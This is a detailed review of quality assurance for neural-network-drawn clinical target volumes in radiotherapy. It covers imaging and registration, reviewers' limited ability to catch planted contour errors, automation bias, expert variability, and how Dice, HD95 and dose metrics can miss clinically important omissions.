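# Quality assurance of machine-drawn clinical target volumes in radiotherapy

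## Target volumes, the images behind them and how software draws them

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, most often in beams aimed at the tumour from outside the body. About half of all people with cancer receive it at some stage (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026, *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*), and current equipment can place the dose to within millimetres. The benefit of that precision depends on the accuracy of the contours, the outlines that clinicians draw on a patient's scans beforehand to mark what to treat and what to spare. The hardest to draw is the clinical target volume (CTV), which consists of the visible tumour, if any remains, and the tissue likely to hold microscopic disease. Neural networks now draw some contours automatically. Quality assurance means checking whether such a contour is fit to use before treating a patient with it.

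### The volumes

Hospitals take their definitions of target volumes from the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements. *Technical guidelines for head and neck cancer IMRT* (Merlotti, Alterio and colleagues, 2014) applies these terms to cancers of the mouth and throat. The gross tumour volume (GTV) is the tumour that doctors can see on imaging or find on examination. The clinical target volume (CTV) includes the GTV and any tissue, next to it or further away, that may hold cancer cells too few for any test to detect. Merlotti and colleagues report no general consensus on how likely hidden disease must be to justify treating that tissue, but doctors typically treat it where they estimate the chance is above 5–10%.

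The planning target volume (PTV) is the CTV plus a further margin, typically 5 mm, that allows for tissue deformation and small day-to-day differences in how the patient lies. An organ at risk is a healthy organ whose dose the plan must limit, such as the spinal cord or a salivary gland.

These volumes rest on different kinds of evidence. The edges of an organ at risk show on a scan, as do those of a GTV, though a GTV's edges are often blurred. The PTV follows from the CTV by simple geometry. The outer edge of the CTV doesn't show on any scan, so doctors have to infer it from the tumour's biology, the routes of lymph drainage and the patient's history.

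### One patient, from scans to dose

*Interobserver Variation Within Planning Target Volume and Organs at Risk* (Baier, Koelbl and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with squamous cell carcinoma of the right tonsil and soft palate. The diagnostic CT showed two diseased lymph nodes on the same side of the neck, 1.5 cm and 1.3 cm across, but according to the radiology report the primary tumour was hard to outline. Panendoscopy, an inspection of the throat through a scope, revealed that the tumour had grown into the floor of the mouth and part of the base of the tongue. The doctors staged the disease as cT3 cN2b cM0, meaning a large primary tumour, several affected nodes on one side and no distant spread.

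Planning starts with another CT, this time in the treatment position. The patient lies face up, usually under a moulded plastic mask that holds the head and shoulders still. CT measures how strongly each bit of tissue weakens X-rays, and the planning software needs those values to calculate dose. CT separates bone, air and soft tissue well, but a tumour can look much like the muscle beside it. MRI, which uses magnetic fields and radio pulses, separates soft tissues better, and Merlotti and colleagues strongly suggest it for tumours of the tongue base. PET shows where an injected tracer collects. The tracer is usually a radioactive sugar that active tumour takes up quickly, but inflamed tissue takes it up too, and the image is coarse. Merlotti and colleagues consider the role of MRI in drawing the GTV better established than that of PET, which some doctors disregard for this purpose. The mix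 of images varies with the disease. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* reports that in rectal cancer, doctors rely largely on MRI for the GTV and on CT for the CTV and the organs.

The patient lies a little differently in each scanner, so somebody has to align the scans, a step called registration, before a finding on one can guide a contour on another. Software searches for the transformation that best matches one scan to the other, then recalculates the moved scan on the other scan's grid of voxels (three-dimensional pixels). A rigid transformation only shifts and rotates the whole scan, which is often not enough in the neck, where the jaw and shoulders move separately from the spine. A deformable transformation also stretches the scan locally, which corrects for a bent neck but can produce a false match where the anatomy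 itself has changed. Either way, a registration error of a few millimetres moves the apparent edge of the tumour by the same amount. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) therefore advises British cancer doctors to review final contours on the primary scan and not only on a fused image.

Once the scans are aligned, the oncologist draws the GTV and expands it to make the CTV. *A GORTEC survey on low-risk CTV-P2 delineation in head and neck cancers*, from a French head-and-neck radiotherapy group, summarises an international consensus that creates the lower-dose CTV for the primary tumour by expanding the GTV by 5 mm and then another 5 mm in every direction. The survey also argues for adapting that shape to the anatomy, because cancer spreads along some routes and stops at some barriers.

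The neck nodes are selected differently, using guidelines that list which of the neck's numbered anatomical levels to treat at each stage. The Danish guideline that Baier and colleagues used as their standard requires treating levels II and III on both sides and level IV on the side of the tumour for this patient's N2 disease, although most of that tissue looks normal. It includes the nodes behind the throat in the CTV only if the tumour involves the back wall of the throat. Endoscopy had found that wall clear, so the guideline excludes these nodes, but nearly all of the ten senior oncologists who contoured the case included them.

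The next step is to set the dose in grays (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. One schedule that Merlotti and colleagues list gives 70 Gy to the known tumour, 63 Gy to tissue at high risk and 58.1 Gy to tissue at low risk, all in the same 35 sessions. Planning software searches for beam settings that give at least 95% of each PTV its prescribed dose while keeping the spinal cord below about 45 Gy and the average dose to at least one parotid gland at or below 26 Gy. Once the oncologist approves the contours and the plan, any mistake in the CTV is repeated in every session. In one trial that Merlotti and colleagues cite, 12% of patients had radiotherapy with major defects in dose or in the choice and drawing of targets, and their two-year rate of disease control in the head and neck was 24% lower.

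### What no scan of the day shows

For the tonsil patient, endoscopy and stage changed the contour. After surgery, the contour depends even more on information from outside the scan, because the tumour is gone and the CTV has to cover the place where it was. Merlotti and colleagues treat the whole operated area as carrying some risk, including any tissue flap used to close the wound. They use scans from before the operation and the surgeon's notes to find the original tumour site within that area.

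Clinicians then divide that area by dose, using the pathologist's report. *De-intensification of postoperative radiotherapy in head and neck cancer* reports a trial in which the former tumour region went into the 64 Gy volume if, among other criteria, the surgeon had removed less than 5 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour. Otherwise it received 56 Gy. A node level received 64 Gy if cancer had broken through the capsule of a node there, and 56 Gy if the cancer had stayed inside. Node levels treated only as a precaution received 50 Gy. A planning CT taken after the operation shows none of these microscopic findings.

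Chemotherapy before radiotherapy creates a similar problem. It may shrink the tumour, and with it the GTV on the new scan, but Merlotti and colleagues recommend that the CTV cover the tumour's extent before chemotherapy. A contour that fits the new scan can therefore be too small.

### How a network turns scans into a contour

The first commercial tools used registration for the contouring itself, warping a set of earlier patients' contours, called an atlas, onto the new scan. They did badly where surgery or a large tumour had distorted the anatomy. Most newer tools use a U-Net-type neural network.

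A U-Net has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder passes small filters over the scan, each computing a weighted sum of neighbouring voxels, and repeatedly shrinks the result. Early filters respond to edges, and deeper ones respond to larger patterns because each value they receive summarises a wider region of anatomy. The decoder then enlarges the result step by step to the full size of the scan. Skip connections link the two halves directly at each size and carry across fine detail, without which the final outline would be blurred.

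The network's final output is one number, z, for each voxel. A standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a value between 0 and 1, so z = 2 becomes 0.88 and z = −1 becomes 0.27. Software then keeps the voxels whose p exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. These voxels form a mask, and its edge is the contour the clinician sees. The clinician usually doesn't see the p values.

A network can take in several scans together as channels, like the red, green and blue channels of a colour photograph. Buchner and colleagues, for example, describe a network for brain metastases, which are visible tumours and not CTVs. It takes four kinds of MRI scan and returns two masks, one for the metastasis and one for the metastasis with the swelling around it. Its filters combine all four scans from the start, so no later value in the network comes from one scan alone. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from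 those values which scan determined a given stretch of the contour. The scans also need to be well registered, because a filter adds up whatever is at the same voxel position, whether or not it is the same tissue.

Developers train the network on past patients' scans and the contours clinicians drew on them, adjusting the weights in the filters until the network's output comes close to those contours. A common penalty for the mismatch at one voxel is the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p is the network's output for that voxel and y is 1 if the voxel lay inside the clinician's contour and 0 if it lay outside. On average, this penalty is smallest when p equals the fraction of past contours that included a voxel with that appearance and surroundings. So a p of 0.7 is, at best, an estimate of how often the clinicians behind the training data would have included the voxel,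 not the probability that it contains cancer.

The network therefore reproduces the habits and mistakes of whoever drew the training contours. Barragan-Montero, Bibal and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a safe and efficient clinical implementation of machine learning*, list the usual problems with training data: too few patients, underrepresented patient groups, poor images and errors in the contours. They also point out that U-Nets can perform well after training on around a hundred patients. This helps hospitals that want their own model, but a collection of that size can easily reflect the practice of only a few doctors.

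A harder limit, which more training patients would not remove, is that a network's output depends only on its input. Suppose two patients have postoperative CTs that look the same, but the pathologist measured 3 mm of healthy tissue around one tumour and 8 mm around the other. A network that receives only the CT will draw the same volumes for both, while the trial's rules could put only the first patient's tumour bed in the 64 Gy volume. Some research models also use text from the patient's record, but the tools in ordinary use mostly work from images.

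### Quality assurance before, during and after

The Royal College of Radiologists divides quality assurance into three levels. The first is commissioning, in which the hospital tests the software on its own patients' cases before clinical use. The College asks for at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, ideally including some difficult ones, such as patients with metal implants, earlier surgery or an unusual build. The team compares the automatic contours with expert ones, works out how the differences would affect the dose, and has clinicians judge the contours by eye. It then uses the results to write a scope of use, which lists the structures, scan types and patients for which the hospital accepts the tool.

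A test on twenty patients will expose a structure that the software regularly draws badly, but it is much less likely to expose a rare failure. An error that affects one patient in fifty has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in any of the twenty.

Every patient's contours therefore need their own check. The College wants the reviewer to check each structure slice by slice and in all three planes, starting with the targets and nearby organs. It holds the professional who approves a contour responsible for its use. Automatic contours tend to be smooth and plausible in shape, which makes their errors harder to spot than a colleague's. The College also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

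The third level is monitoring over time, which is needed because software, scanners and local habits all change. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (2025) describes how one hospital tracked its staff's edits to the automatic contours of healthy organs in 1,255 patients over 18 months. The share of organs that nobody edited rose from 21.5% to 40%. The audit linked changes in editing to new software versions, changes in local practice and staff no longer correcting details without clinical importance. Those reasons are reassuring, but growing automation bias would also raise this share, so a count of edits alone cannot show whether the rise is harmless. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* covered eight English hospital trusts and found that only two of the six departments using such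 software reported any audit after adopting it.

### How far clinics use it

Automatic contouring of healthy organs is now routine in much of Europe. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025*, published in June 2026 and answered by every cancer centre in the UK, 81% of centres used AI to contour primary tumours, organs at risk or both. Three quarters of those said it reduced their workload. The census does not separate tumours from organs, so the 81% is little guide to how many centres use AI for targets. In the Netherlands, 11 of 18 centres reported introducing automatic contouring successfully, according to an interview study in *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the congress of ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society.

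The best figures for the CTV alone come from *Contouring in transition* (Vorbach, Putz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of German-speaking countries carried out in summer 2024. Of 163 respondents, 107 used AI contouring in routine practice, and more than 90% of these used it for organs in each main region of the body. When asked about using automatic structures to define the CTV, 43.9% of the users said that their software could not do this, 33.7% saw no benefit and 22.4% said that it saved time. Only 12% of the people invited took part, and enthusiasts may well have been more likely to respond, so even the 22.4% could be too high. Products have also developed since the survey.

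Commercial tools already go beyond organs and draw lymph node levels, which oncologists use to build a CTV. Miovecz, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of three deep learning contouring models*, tested three products that draw neck node levels I to V on CT, in 20 patients with cancers of the larynx or lower throat. Drawing by hand took 16 minutes for the nodes and 28 for the organs, while reviewing the automatic versions of both took about five minutes. For the tonsil patient, such a tool could draw level IV on both sides of the neck, but the oncologist would still have to know that the guideline calls for only one side.

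Some targets follow the anatomy closely enough for a network to draw them whole. In ten patients with rectal cancer, *CT-based auto-segmentation of multiple target volumes for all-in-one radiotherapy* reports average Dice scores (overlap with the manual contour, from 0 to 1) of 0.93 and 0.88 for two CTVs, against 0.78 for the visible tumour. The CTVs scored higher despite being invisible, probably because a pelvic CTV consists largely of standard regions that look similar from patient to patient, while tumours differ in size and place. Typical cases are therefore easier for the software, and a reviewer most needs to catch the patient whose target should depart from the standard.

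## Why looking at a target contour is not enough

A reviewer checks an automatic contour of the spinal cord by comparing the line with the edge of the cord on the same slice. In their review, Barragan-Montero and colleagues call this visual inspection rudimentary but accept that it is manageable for organs when there is time before treatment. For targets, they argue that "a simple visual check" is not enough. Doctors draw a CTV from MRI, PET, endoscopy and examination reports as well as CT, which in their view leaves too many variables to judge by eye. They suggest using software that explains its contours, through saliency maps or in clinical terms.

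The argument takes up only a few sentences of a long review, which includes no experiment to support it. The phrase "too many variables" also covers several problems, some much easier to fix than others.

### Where the visual check fails

The outer edge of a CTV often follows no visible boundary. If a protocol calls for 10 mm of tissue around a tumour, a contour drawn at 7 mm looks just as good, because the tissue is the same on both sides of the line. How much this matters depends on the disease. In early prostate cancer, the CTV can be the prostate alone, whose outline is at least partly visible on CT. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026), some bladder cancer CTVs included only the part of the bladder wall around the tumour, so the contour had to cut across the wall at a point that no scan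 shows.

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested whether reviewers notice a wrong distance. They planted the error in the PTV, whose margin follows a simple written rule, so it should have been easier to check than a CTV. Five physicists reviewed 20 automatically generated prostate plans with the rule in front of them: 4 mm behind the prostate and 6 mm in every other direction. Four of the plans instead had a 3 mm margin in every direction. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but flagged between 37% and 87% of the correct margins as wrong. Half of the plans had "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the structure's name, but this made no difference.

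The physicists explained that margins are hard to measure on screen because they are three-dimensional and some structures are small. In the faulty plans, the dose reaching at least 98% of the prostate PTV looked adequate at a median of 59.0 Gy, but it was only 56.2 Gy for the PTV that the rule required.

A CTV reviewer also has to use the right scans. *Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR‐Linac adapt‐to‐shape workflow*, which covers treatment guided by MRI at each session, ranked adjusting contours on the wrong scan among the most serious risks. Staff might pick an unsuitable type of MRI image, or one from a different day. Misalignment is harder to notice, because if the network and the reviewer both work from the same badly registered scans, the contour will match the images and still be in the wrong place. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine, in guidance cited by Guberina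 and colleagues, asks the treating oncologist to review the registration as well.

Some evidence needed to check a target contour, such as the pathologist's findings after surgery, does not appear in any image, so examining the images more closely will not reveal it. Reviewers, unlike most contouring software, can open the pathology report. This part of the problem is easy to solve if somebody has time to read the report and compare it with the contour.

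A contour can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a network includes a nodal level because most patients in its training data had that level treated, and the current patient happens to need it. This patient comes to no harm, and the reviewer has nothing to correct. But each such contour makes the reviewer trust the tool more, and the tool will draw the same level for a patient who doesn't need it. This matters when deciding how far to trust the software, but has little bearing on whether to approve a single contour.

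### A neck contour that looks right

For the patient with tonsil cancer, the Danish guideline calls for levels II and III on both sides of the neck and level IV on the right. If the software omits only level IV, the contour on the right stops at the lower edge of the cricoid cartilage, the ring at the base of the voice box, where level III ends. The contour is smooth and matches the other side, and the CT below it shows only small nodes like those in healthy people. A reviewer can scroll through every slice in all three planes and find nothing wrong, because this could be the correct contour for a patient with less advanced disease.

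Suppose a PET scan shows strong tracer uptake in a 7 mm node in level IV, centred 6 mm below the contour. Radiologists commonly start to suspect a neck node on CT at about 10 mm, so this one was too small to raise suspicion by its size. The PET scan makes the omission obvious if the scans line up. But if the patient's chin was higher during the PET scan, and the registration leaves the PET image 8 mm too high at the node, the bright spot will appear 2 mm inside the contour. The reviewer will then have consulted the right scan and still wrongly believe that the contour includes the node.

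A reviewer can see even less after surgery. Suppose the surgeon removed the nodes on the right, and the pathologist found that cancer had broken through the capsule of one in level IV. Under the rules of the postoperative trial described earlier, that level belongs in the 64 Gy volume. The planning CT shows scar tissue and perhaps some surgical clips, but the reviewer can learn about the broken capsule from the pathology report and, if the report gives the node's level, check that the 64 Gy volume includes it.

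A colleague looking at the same CT would probably approve the contour too. The reliable way to find a missing lymph node level is to work out which levels the patient needs treated before looking at the ones the software drew.

### How many planted errors reviewers catch

Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) tested a very similar mistake in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*. They used the Radiation Planning Assistant, software from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas that contours and plans automatically once a clinician has filled in a request form. They entered the wrong nodal levels on the form for a head and neck patient, which would have led the software to draw the wrong CTV. Four oncology residents, doctors in specialist training, compared the forms with the patients' prescriptions, without seeing any images or knowing that there were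 errors to find. Two missed the wrong levels. All four had trouble with the form's condensed layout, so the team changed it, and five new residents then caught every error. The clearer layout seems to have been enough to fix the problem, though the groups were tiny.

In the same study, the team introduced an obvious error by deleting ten slices from an automatic CTV for cervical cancer, which left gaps in the contour. It then asked physicists to approve the contours in a slice-by-slice PDF. A software bug forced the team to restart the test, and every physicist in the restarted version missed the gaps. Even so, they rated their confidence in using the tool at 4 out of 5. They said that the PDF was overwhelmingly long and that they weren't used to being responsible for contours. The team concluded that this step could not serve as a check on contours and that oncologists would have to review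 them thoroughly before approving the plan.

Checklists seem to help. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) gave eight physicists ten automatic plans, five of them with planted errors, and later a similar set with a checklist. The share of errors caught rose from 68% to 88%. One error was a CTV that did not match the prescription. Four of the physicists caught it without the checklist, and all eight caught it with the checklist. Practice may explain some of the gain, because everyone used the checklist in the second round. In a second experiment, the team randomly assigned physics residents to work with or without a shorter checklist. Those with it caught 70% of errors and those without it caught 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. All eight residents without the checklist missed the faulty CTV, as did five of the six who had it. Nealon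 and colleagues note that a CTV made up of nodal regions is difficult to judge by eye, especially for people with little clinical experience.

Doctors also miss many problems when they review one another's work. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, inserted plans with simulated errors into the meetings where oncologists discuss their colleagues' cases. Attendees detected 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. Lack of time may be one reason. According to *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions*, such reviews take about 2.7 minutes per patient on average, or 7 minutes if the case needs discussion.

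These percentages cover very different errors, and most come from small groups, so they cannot be combined into a catch rate for CTV errors. Also, the physicists who reviewed contours and plans in the Texas studies had never met the patients. A treating oncologist, who has examined the patient and read the reports, might do better.

### How far experts disagree

A gap of ten slices is plainly an error, but with many CTVs the reviewer first has to decide whether a difference is an error, because experts draw different contours for the same patient. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, asked two oncologists with more than ten years' experience to contour 15 patients whose CTV was the whole prostate. The two oncologists' contours had an average Dice score of 0.78 against each other. When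 each oncologist contoured the same patients again at least two weeks later, their scores against their own earlier contours were only 0.86 and 0.83. Organs are not always easier to judge than targets. The two agreed better on the bladder, at 0.91, but slightly worse on the rectum, at 0.76, probably because where the rectum begins and ends is partly a matter of convention.

The differences can be much larger after surgery to remove the prostate, when the CTV has to cover the place where it was. *Variability in target delineation of cervical carcinoma*, a Korean study, cites an experiment by Mitchell and colleagues in which six oncologists contoured three such patients. The largest CTV for a patient was 3.7 times the volume of the smallest. At least three weeks later the same doctors contoured the patients again, this time following a protocol, and the ratio fell to 2.0.

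That is a big improvement, but the gap is still wide. If one volume is r times another, their Dice score cannot exceed 2/(1 + r), even when the smaller one lies inside the larger. The best possible score between the smallest and largest volumes was therefore 0.43 before the protocol and 0.67 after it. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the patients a second time.

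Guidelines also helped in other studies, at least where doctors had disagreed widely. *Dosimetric impact of inter-observer variability for 3D conformal radiotherapy* reports that guidelines considerably reduced the differences between CTVs for rectal cancer. According to the paper, this matters most for techniques that shape the dose closely around the target, because little dose falls outside the contour to make up for a miss. In *Harmonization of the Volume of Interest Delineation among All Eleven Radiotherapy Centers*, senior oncologists from across the north of France contoured three prostate cancer cases, agreed on guidelines and then contoured the cases again. The guidelines did not improve agreement in the low-risk case, because the doctors had agreed well from the start.

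One recent result does not fit this pattern. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten oncologists independently contoured 100 chest cases and that their overlap exceeded 0.95 for every structure, including the CTV. Overlap was measured as intersection over union, which is stricter than Dice, so 0.95 corresponds to a Dice score of about 0.97. It is hard to explain how ten people could agree so closely on an edge they cannot see, particularly as junior oncologists in the same project scored only 0.861 without AI.

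Clinicians' contours usually differ by a few millimetres, so a reviewer can reasonably leave the software's contour alone when it differs from their own by that much. But the reviewer will also accept a real error of the same size, because it looks like ordinary disagreement.

### Editing a contour that is already there

Automation bias makes this worse. The most direct evidence for CTVs comes from Guberina and colleagues, who studied bladder cancer patients at a hospital in Essen. The bladder fills and moves during treatment, so software there carries the CTV over from one scan to the next by registration, guided by AI contours of the bladder and rectum. No network draws the CTV itself, but the clinician still has to review and correct a ready-made contour.

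The researchers took pairs of scans from the same session and transferred the CTV from the first to the second in three ways. They chose 13 short stretches of contour where two of the methods differed by more than 5 mm and a nearby landmark, such as the pubic bone, showed the correct position. Thirteen physicians corrected the contours without knowing which method had produced them. They could see the first scan, with its approved CTV, beside the second, so conditions for a visual check were close to ideal.

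The 13 stretches and 13 physicians gave 169 comparisons between a worse and a better starting contour. The worse one was still worse after correction in 151 of them (89%). If the starting contour had made no difference, this would have happened about half the time. On average, 70% of the original error remained, so an edge that started 10 mm out of place ended up 7 mm out. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective left all of it. Physicians with at least two years of contouring experience did better than beginners by about 12 or 13 percentage points.

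The physicians made larger changes to the worse contours in 119 of the 169 comparisons, so they had noticed that something was wrong, but they didn't correct them enough. Some of this may be caution rather than bias, since the treatment machine's built-in CT produces poorer images than a planning scanner, and it makes sense not to move a line without a clear reason on the scan. However, the physicians corrected both versions on the same scan, so poor images alone cannot explain why the result depended on the starting contour.

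The study is limited because it took place at one hospital and the researchers deliberately chose places where the methods disagreed. The areas that the corrected contours still missed were also small, typically 1.4% of the CTV. With a 3 mm PTV margin, 23% of these areas received too little dose, compared with 8% with a 7 mm margin. A wider margin therefore protects against uncorrected errors, but it also irradiates more healthy tissue.

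Arjmandi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a commercial neural network. Two oncologists contoured patients by hand and, two months later, edited the network's contours of the same patients. Agreement on the CTV rose from 0.78 with manual contouring to 0.89 with editing. But when the team compared the contours of 25 patients with a consensus drawn by three experts, the oncologists' manual contours were more accurate than their edited ones.

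| Prostate CTV compared with the expert consensus | Average Dice score |
|---|---|
| Network, unedited | 0.74 |
| Network, edited by first oncologist | 0.81 |
| Network, edited by second oncologist | 0.80 |
| First oncologist, by hand | 0.85 |
| Second oncologist, by hand | 0.83 |

Editing improved the network's contours, but both oncologists' edited versions were still less accurate than the contours they had drawn on their own. The oncologists agreed more with each other after editing because they had kept some of the same mistakes. When two reviewers start from the same automatic contour, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the result is right.

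Arjmandi and colleagues also suggest, more charitably, that the oncologists may have seen the remaining differences and judged them too small to matter. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the contours alone, so the team proposes interviewing clinicians after they finish editing.

Less experienced doctors may do better by following the software. In the chest study by Ahmed and colleagues, AI assistance raised the junior oncologists' overlap score from 0.861 to 0.925 and cut contouring time by 75–80%. But the unedited AI contours also scored 0.925, so the juniors' review did not, on average, make the contours more accurate.

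Not every study finds a bias. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, four oncologists accepted 85 of 96 pelvic contours drawn by hand and 89 of 96 edited from an automatic version, a difference well within chance. However, three of the four types of structure were organs, and the fourth was the pelvic lymph nodes. A yes-or-no judgement would also miss the partial corrections that Guberina and colleagues measured in millimetres.

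*ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations for radiologists, warns that heavy workloads, time pressure and inexperience increase the risk of automation bias. It suggests watching for final contours that move closer to those of an unchanged model while editing time falls. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* (De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues, 2024) lists automation bias among the risks of automatic target contours and human oversight among the safeguards, but automation bias weakens that oversight.

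### What visual review does well

Visual review can still catch some errors. In *Prospects for daily online adaptive radiotherapy via ethos for prostate cancer patients*, clinicians edited the automatic contours in 96% of 250 treatment sessions. Most changes were small, and the most common was to trim the CTV where it extended along the seminal vesicles beyond the 1 cm that the hospital's guideline allowed. The reviewers also found one patient whose CTV the software had drawn far too small. However, the study used the corrected contours as the truth, so it could not count errors that the reviewers missed.

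People can also notice problems that a score does not show. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, reviewers rejected the contour of a partly collapsed lung even though its overlap scores were good. Although this example was an organ, similar judgement matters for targets. *Validation of different automated segmentation models for target volume contouring*, which tested tools for breast cancer and the nearby lymph nodes, notes that complex cases sometimes require departing from the guidelines and leaves that decision to the treating oncologist.

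Review by colleagues also leads to corrections. According to *Peer review in radiation oncology*, it changes 3.3% to 12.2% of treatment plans, and the target volume is one of the most common reasons. Changes are among the most frequent in head and neck cancers, although the figures range from 1% to 66% across studies. Barragan-Montero and colleagues expect better tools to reduce human checking but not replace it. Current systems for adapting treatment at each session still require a clinician's approval.

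Several imperfect checks can also combine into a good one. *Quality control quantification* examined which routine checks could have detected a set of radiotherapy incidents. A physicist's review of the plan before treatment could have caught 63%, and every other check less than half, but seven checks together could have caught 97%. The gain depends on the checks missing different errors. Two reviewers who each catch half of all errors will catch three quarters between them if their misses are unrelated. If both look at the same CT and neither reads the pathology report, the second reviewer may add almost nothing.

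## Deciding what counts as an error

Anyone checking a contour must first decide which differences matter. Researchers mostly use four standards: how much the contour overlaps a reference contour, how far apart the two surfaces are, how the difference changes the dose, and whether an expert would accept the contour. A contour can pass one and fail another. The first three normally need a reference contour, which a new patient doesn't have, so hospitals mainly apply them when commissioning or auditing software, or use tools that predict the scores.

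Most studies judge contours by geometric measures of overlap and distance. According to *Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring*, 99.1% of studies that present a contouring model report geometric agreement, while only 23.1% report the effect on dose.

### Overlap

If C is the contour under test, R is the reference and |C| means the volume of C, the Dice score is

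Dice = 2|C ∩ R| / (|C| + |R|)

where C ∩ R is the volume that both contours include. *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* (2026), a study of tumours on PET, gives an equivalent form that is more revealing:

Dice = 1 − (missed volume + extra volume) / (|C| + |R|)

The score sums the tissue that the contour wrongly omits and the tissue that it wrongly includes. For a CTV, omitting tissue may leave cancer untreated, while including too much irradiates healthy tissue.

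Suppose the reference CTV is 500 cm³. Contour A matches it except for an omitted 15 cm³ nodal region, so its Dice score is 2 × 485/(485 + 500) = 0.985. Contour B covers the whole CTV but extends 2 mm beyond it in every direction. If the CTV is a sphere, its radius is 49.2 mm, and the extra 2 mm increases the volume to about 563 cm³. The Dice score is then 2 × 500/(500 + 563) = 0.94. Contour A scores higher even though it may leave disease untreated. A contour 2 mm too small everywhere would also score 0.94, although it leaves out 58 cm³ of the target.

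The score also depends on the structure's size. The same 2 mm expansion of a 15 cm³ sphere gives a Dice score of 0.82, so a fixed pass mark is much stricter for small structures. This can distort comparisons between groups of patients, as *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* (2025) demonstrates by enlarging and shrinking men's and women's organ contours by a uniform margin.

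### Distance between surfaces

The Hausdorff distance measures the largest gap between two surfaces. Because a single stray voxel can determine it, most studies use the 95th-percentile version, HD95. The software measures the distance from each point c on the surface of C to the nearest point r on the surface of R, and takes the 95th percentile of these distances. It then repeats the measurement from R to C and keeps the larger result:

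h₉₅(C, R) = 95th percentile, over all c, of the distance from c to the nearest r

HD95 = max{h₉₅(C, R), h₉₅(R, C)}

Measuring from contour A alone would give zero, because every point on its surface also lies on the reference. Measuring from the reference as well detects the region missing from A. If that region is a separate ball, it makes up about 9% of the reference surface, which is enough to raise HD95 above 10 mm. Contour B's HD95 is 2 mm, so HD95 ranks the two contours correctly.

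HD95 can miss a smaller omission, however. If the missing ball were 5 cm³, or about 2 cm across, it would make up less than 5% of the reference surface. HD95 would then be exactly zero, and Dice would be 0.995. HD95 can also leave out large distances in real contours. In *CT-based auto-segmentation of multiple target volumes for all-in-one radiotherapy*, the rectal CTV that scored 0.93 for Dice had an average HD95 of 3.3 mm but an average maximum distance of 13.6 mm.

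A third measure, surface Dice, is the share of the two surfaces that lies within a chosen tolerance of each other. Its score for the example depends entirely on the tolerance.

| Measure | Contour A: nodal region missing | Contour B: 2 mm too large |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.985 | 0.94 |
| HD95 | over 10 mm | 2 mm |
| Surface Dice, 1 mm tolerance | 0.95 | 0 |
| Surface Dice, 3 mm tolerance | 0.95 | 1 |
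| Missed volume | 15 cm³ | 0 |
| Extra volume | 0 | 63 cm³ |

Surface Dice with a sensible tolerance seems to match clinicians' judgement better than the other measures. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of 13 measures in 49 female pelvis cases, in which surface Dice with a tolerance of 1 to 3 mm was the best guide to clinical acceptability. But surface Dice still gives contour A a score of 0.95, which many people would read as a good result. The last two rows of the table are the easiest to interpret, and any program that calculates Dice already has the numbers for them.

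### Effect on dose

The most direct way to test the effect on dose is to plan treatment from the automatic contour and measure the dose to the reference contour. *Clinical evaluation on automatic segmentation results of convolutional neural networks* (2023) reports this test in 47 patients with rectal cancer. The better of two networks drew CTVs with an average Dice score of 0.96. The researchers added a 5 mm margin and planned a dose of 50.4 Gy. They compared the dose the reference PTV received in this plan with the dose it received in a plan based on the reference contours.

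The D95, the dose that at least 95% of the volume receives, differed by a median of about 4%, and the D98 differed by about 10%. When the team kept the reference CTV and used the network's organ contours instead, both changed by less than 0.2%. This suggests that the larger differences came from the CTV rather than from random variation between plans.

Dice was still informative in that study. Its correlation with the change in D95 ranged from −0.54 to −0.79 across three contouring methods, so it accounted for roughly 30% to 60% of the variation. Baroudi and colleagues cite a cervical cancer study in which Dice correlated only weakly to moderately with D98.

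Low overlap doesn't always mean poor dose coverage. In *Clinical validation of deep learning algorithms for radiotherapy targeting*, Hosny, Bitterman and colleagues (2022) tested networks that draw visible lung tumours and affected nodes. The median Dice against contours from a multicentre trial was only about 0.7. Yet in 28 of the patients, the team found no significant difference in dose coverage between planning volumes based on the trial's contours and those based on the network's. With so few patients, this is weak evidence that the two were equivalent.

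The choice of dose measure also affects whether an error is detected. Hosny and colleagues used D95 and V95, the percentage of the target that receives at least 95% of the prescribed dose. With contour A, 97% of the reference CTV could receive the full dose, so D95 would meet the prescription even if the missing nodes received nothing. V95 would fall by only three percentage points, whereas D98 and the minimum dose would fall sharply. The networks' failures in that study included leaving out groups of lymph nodes in the chest.

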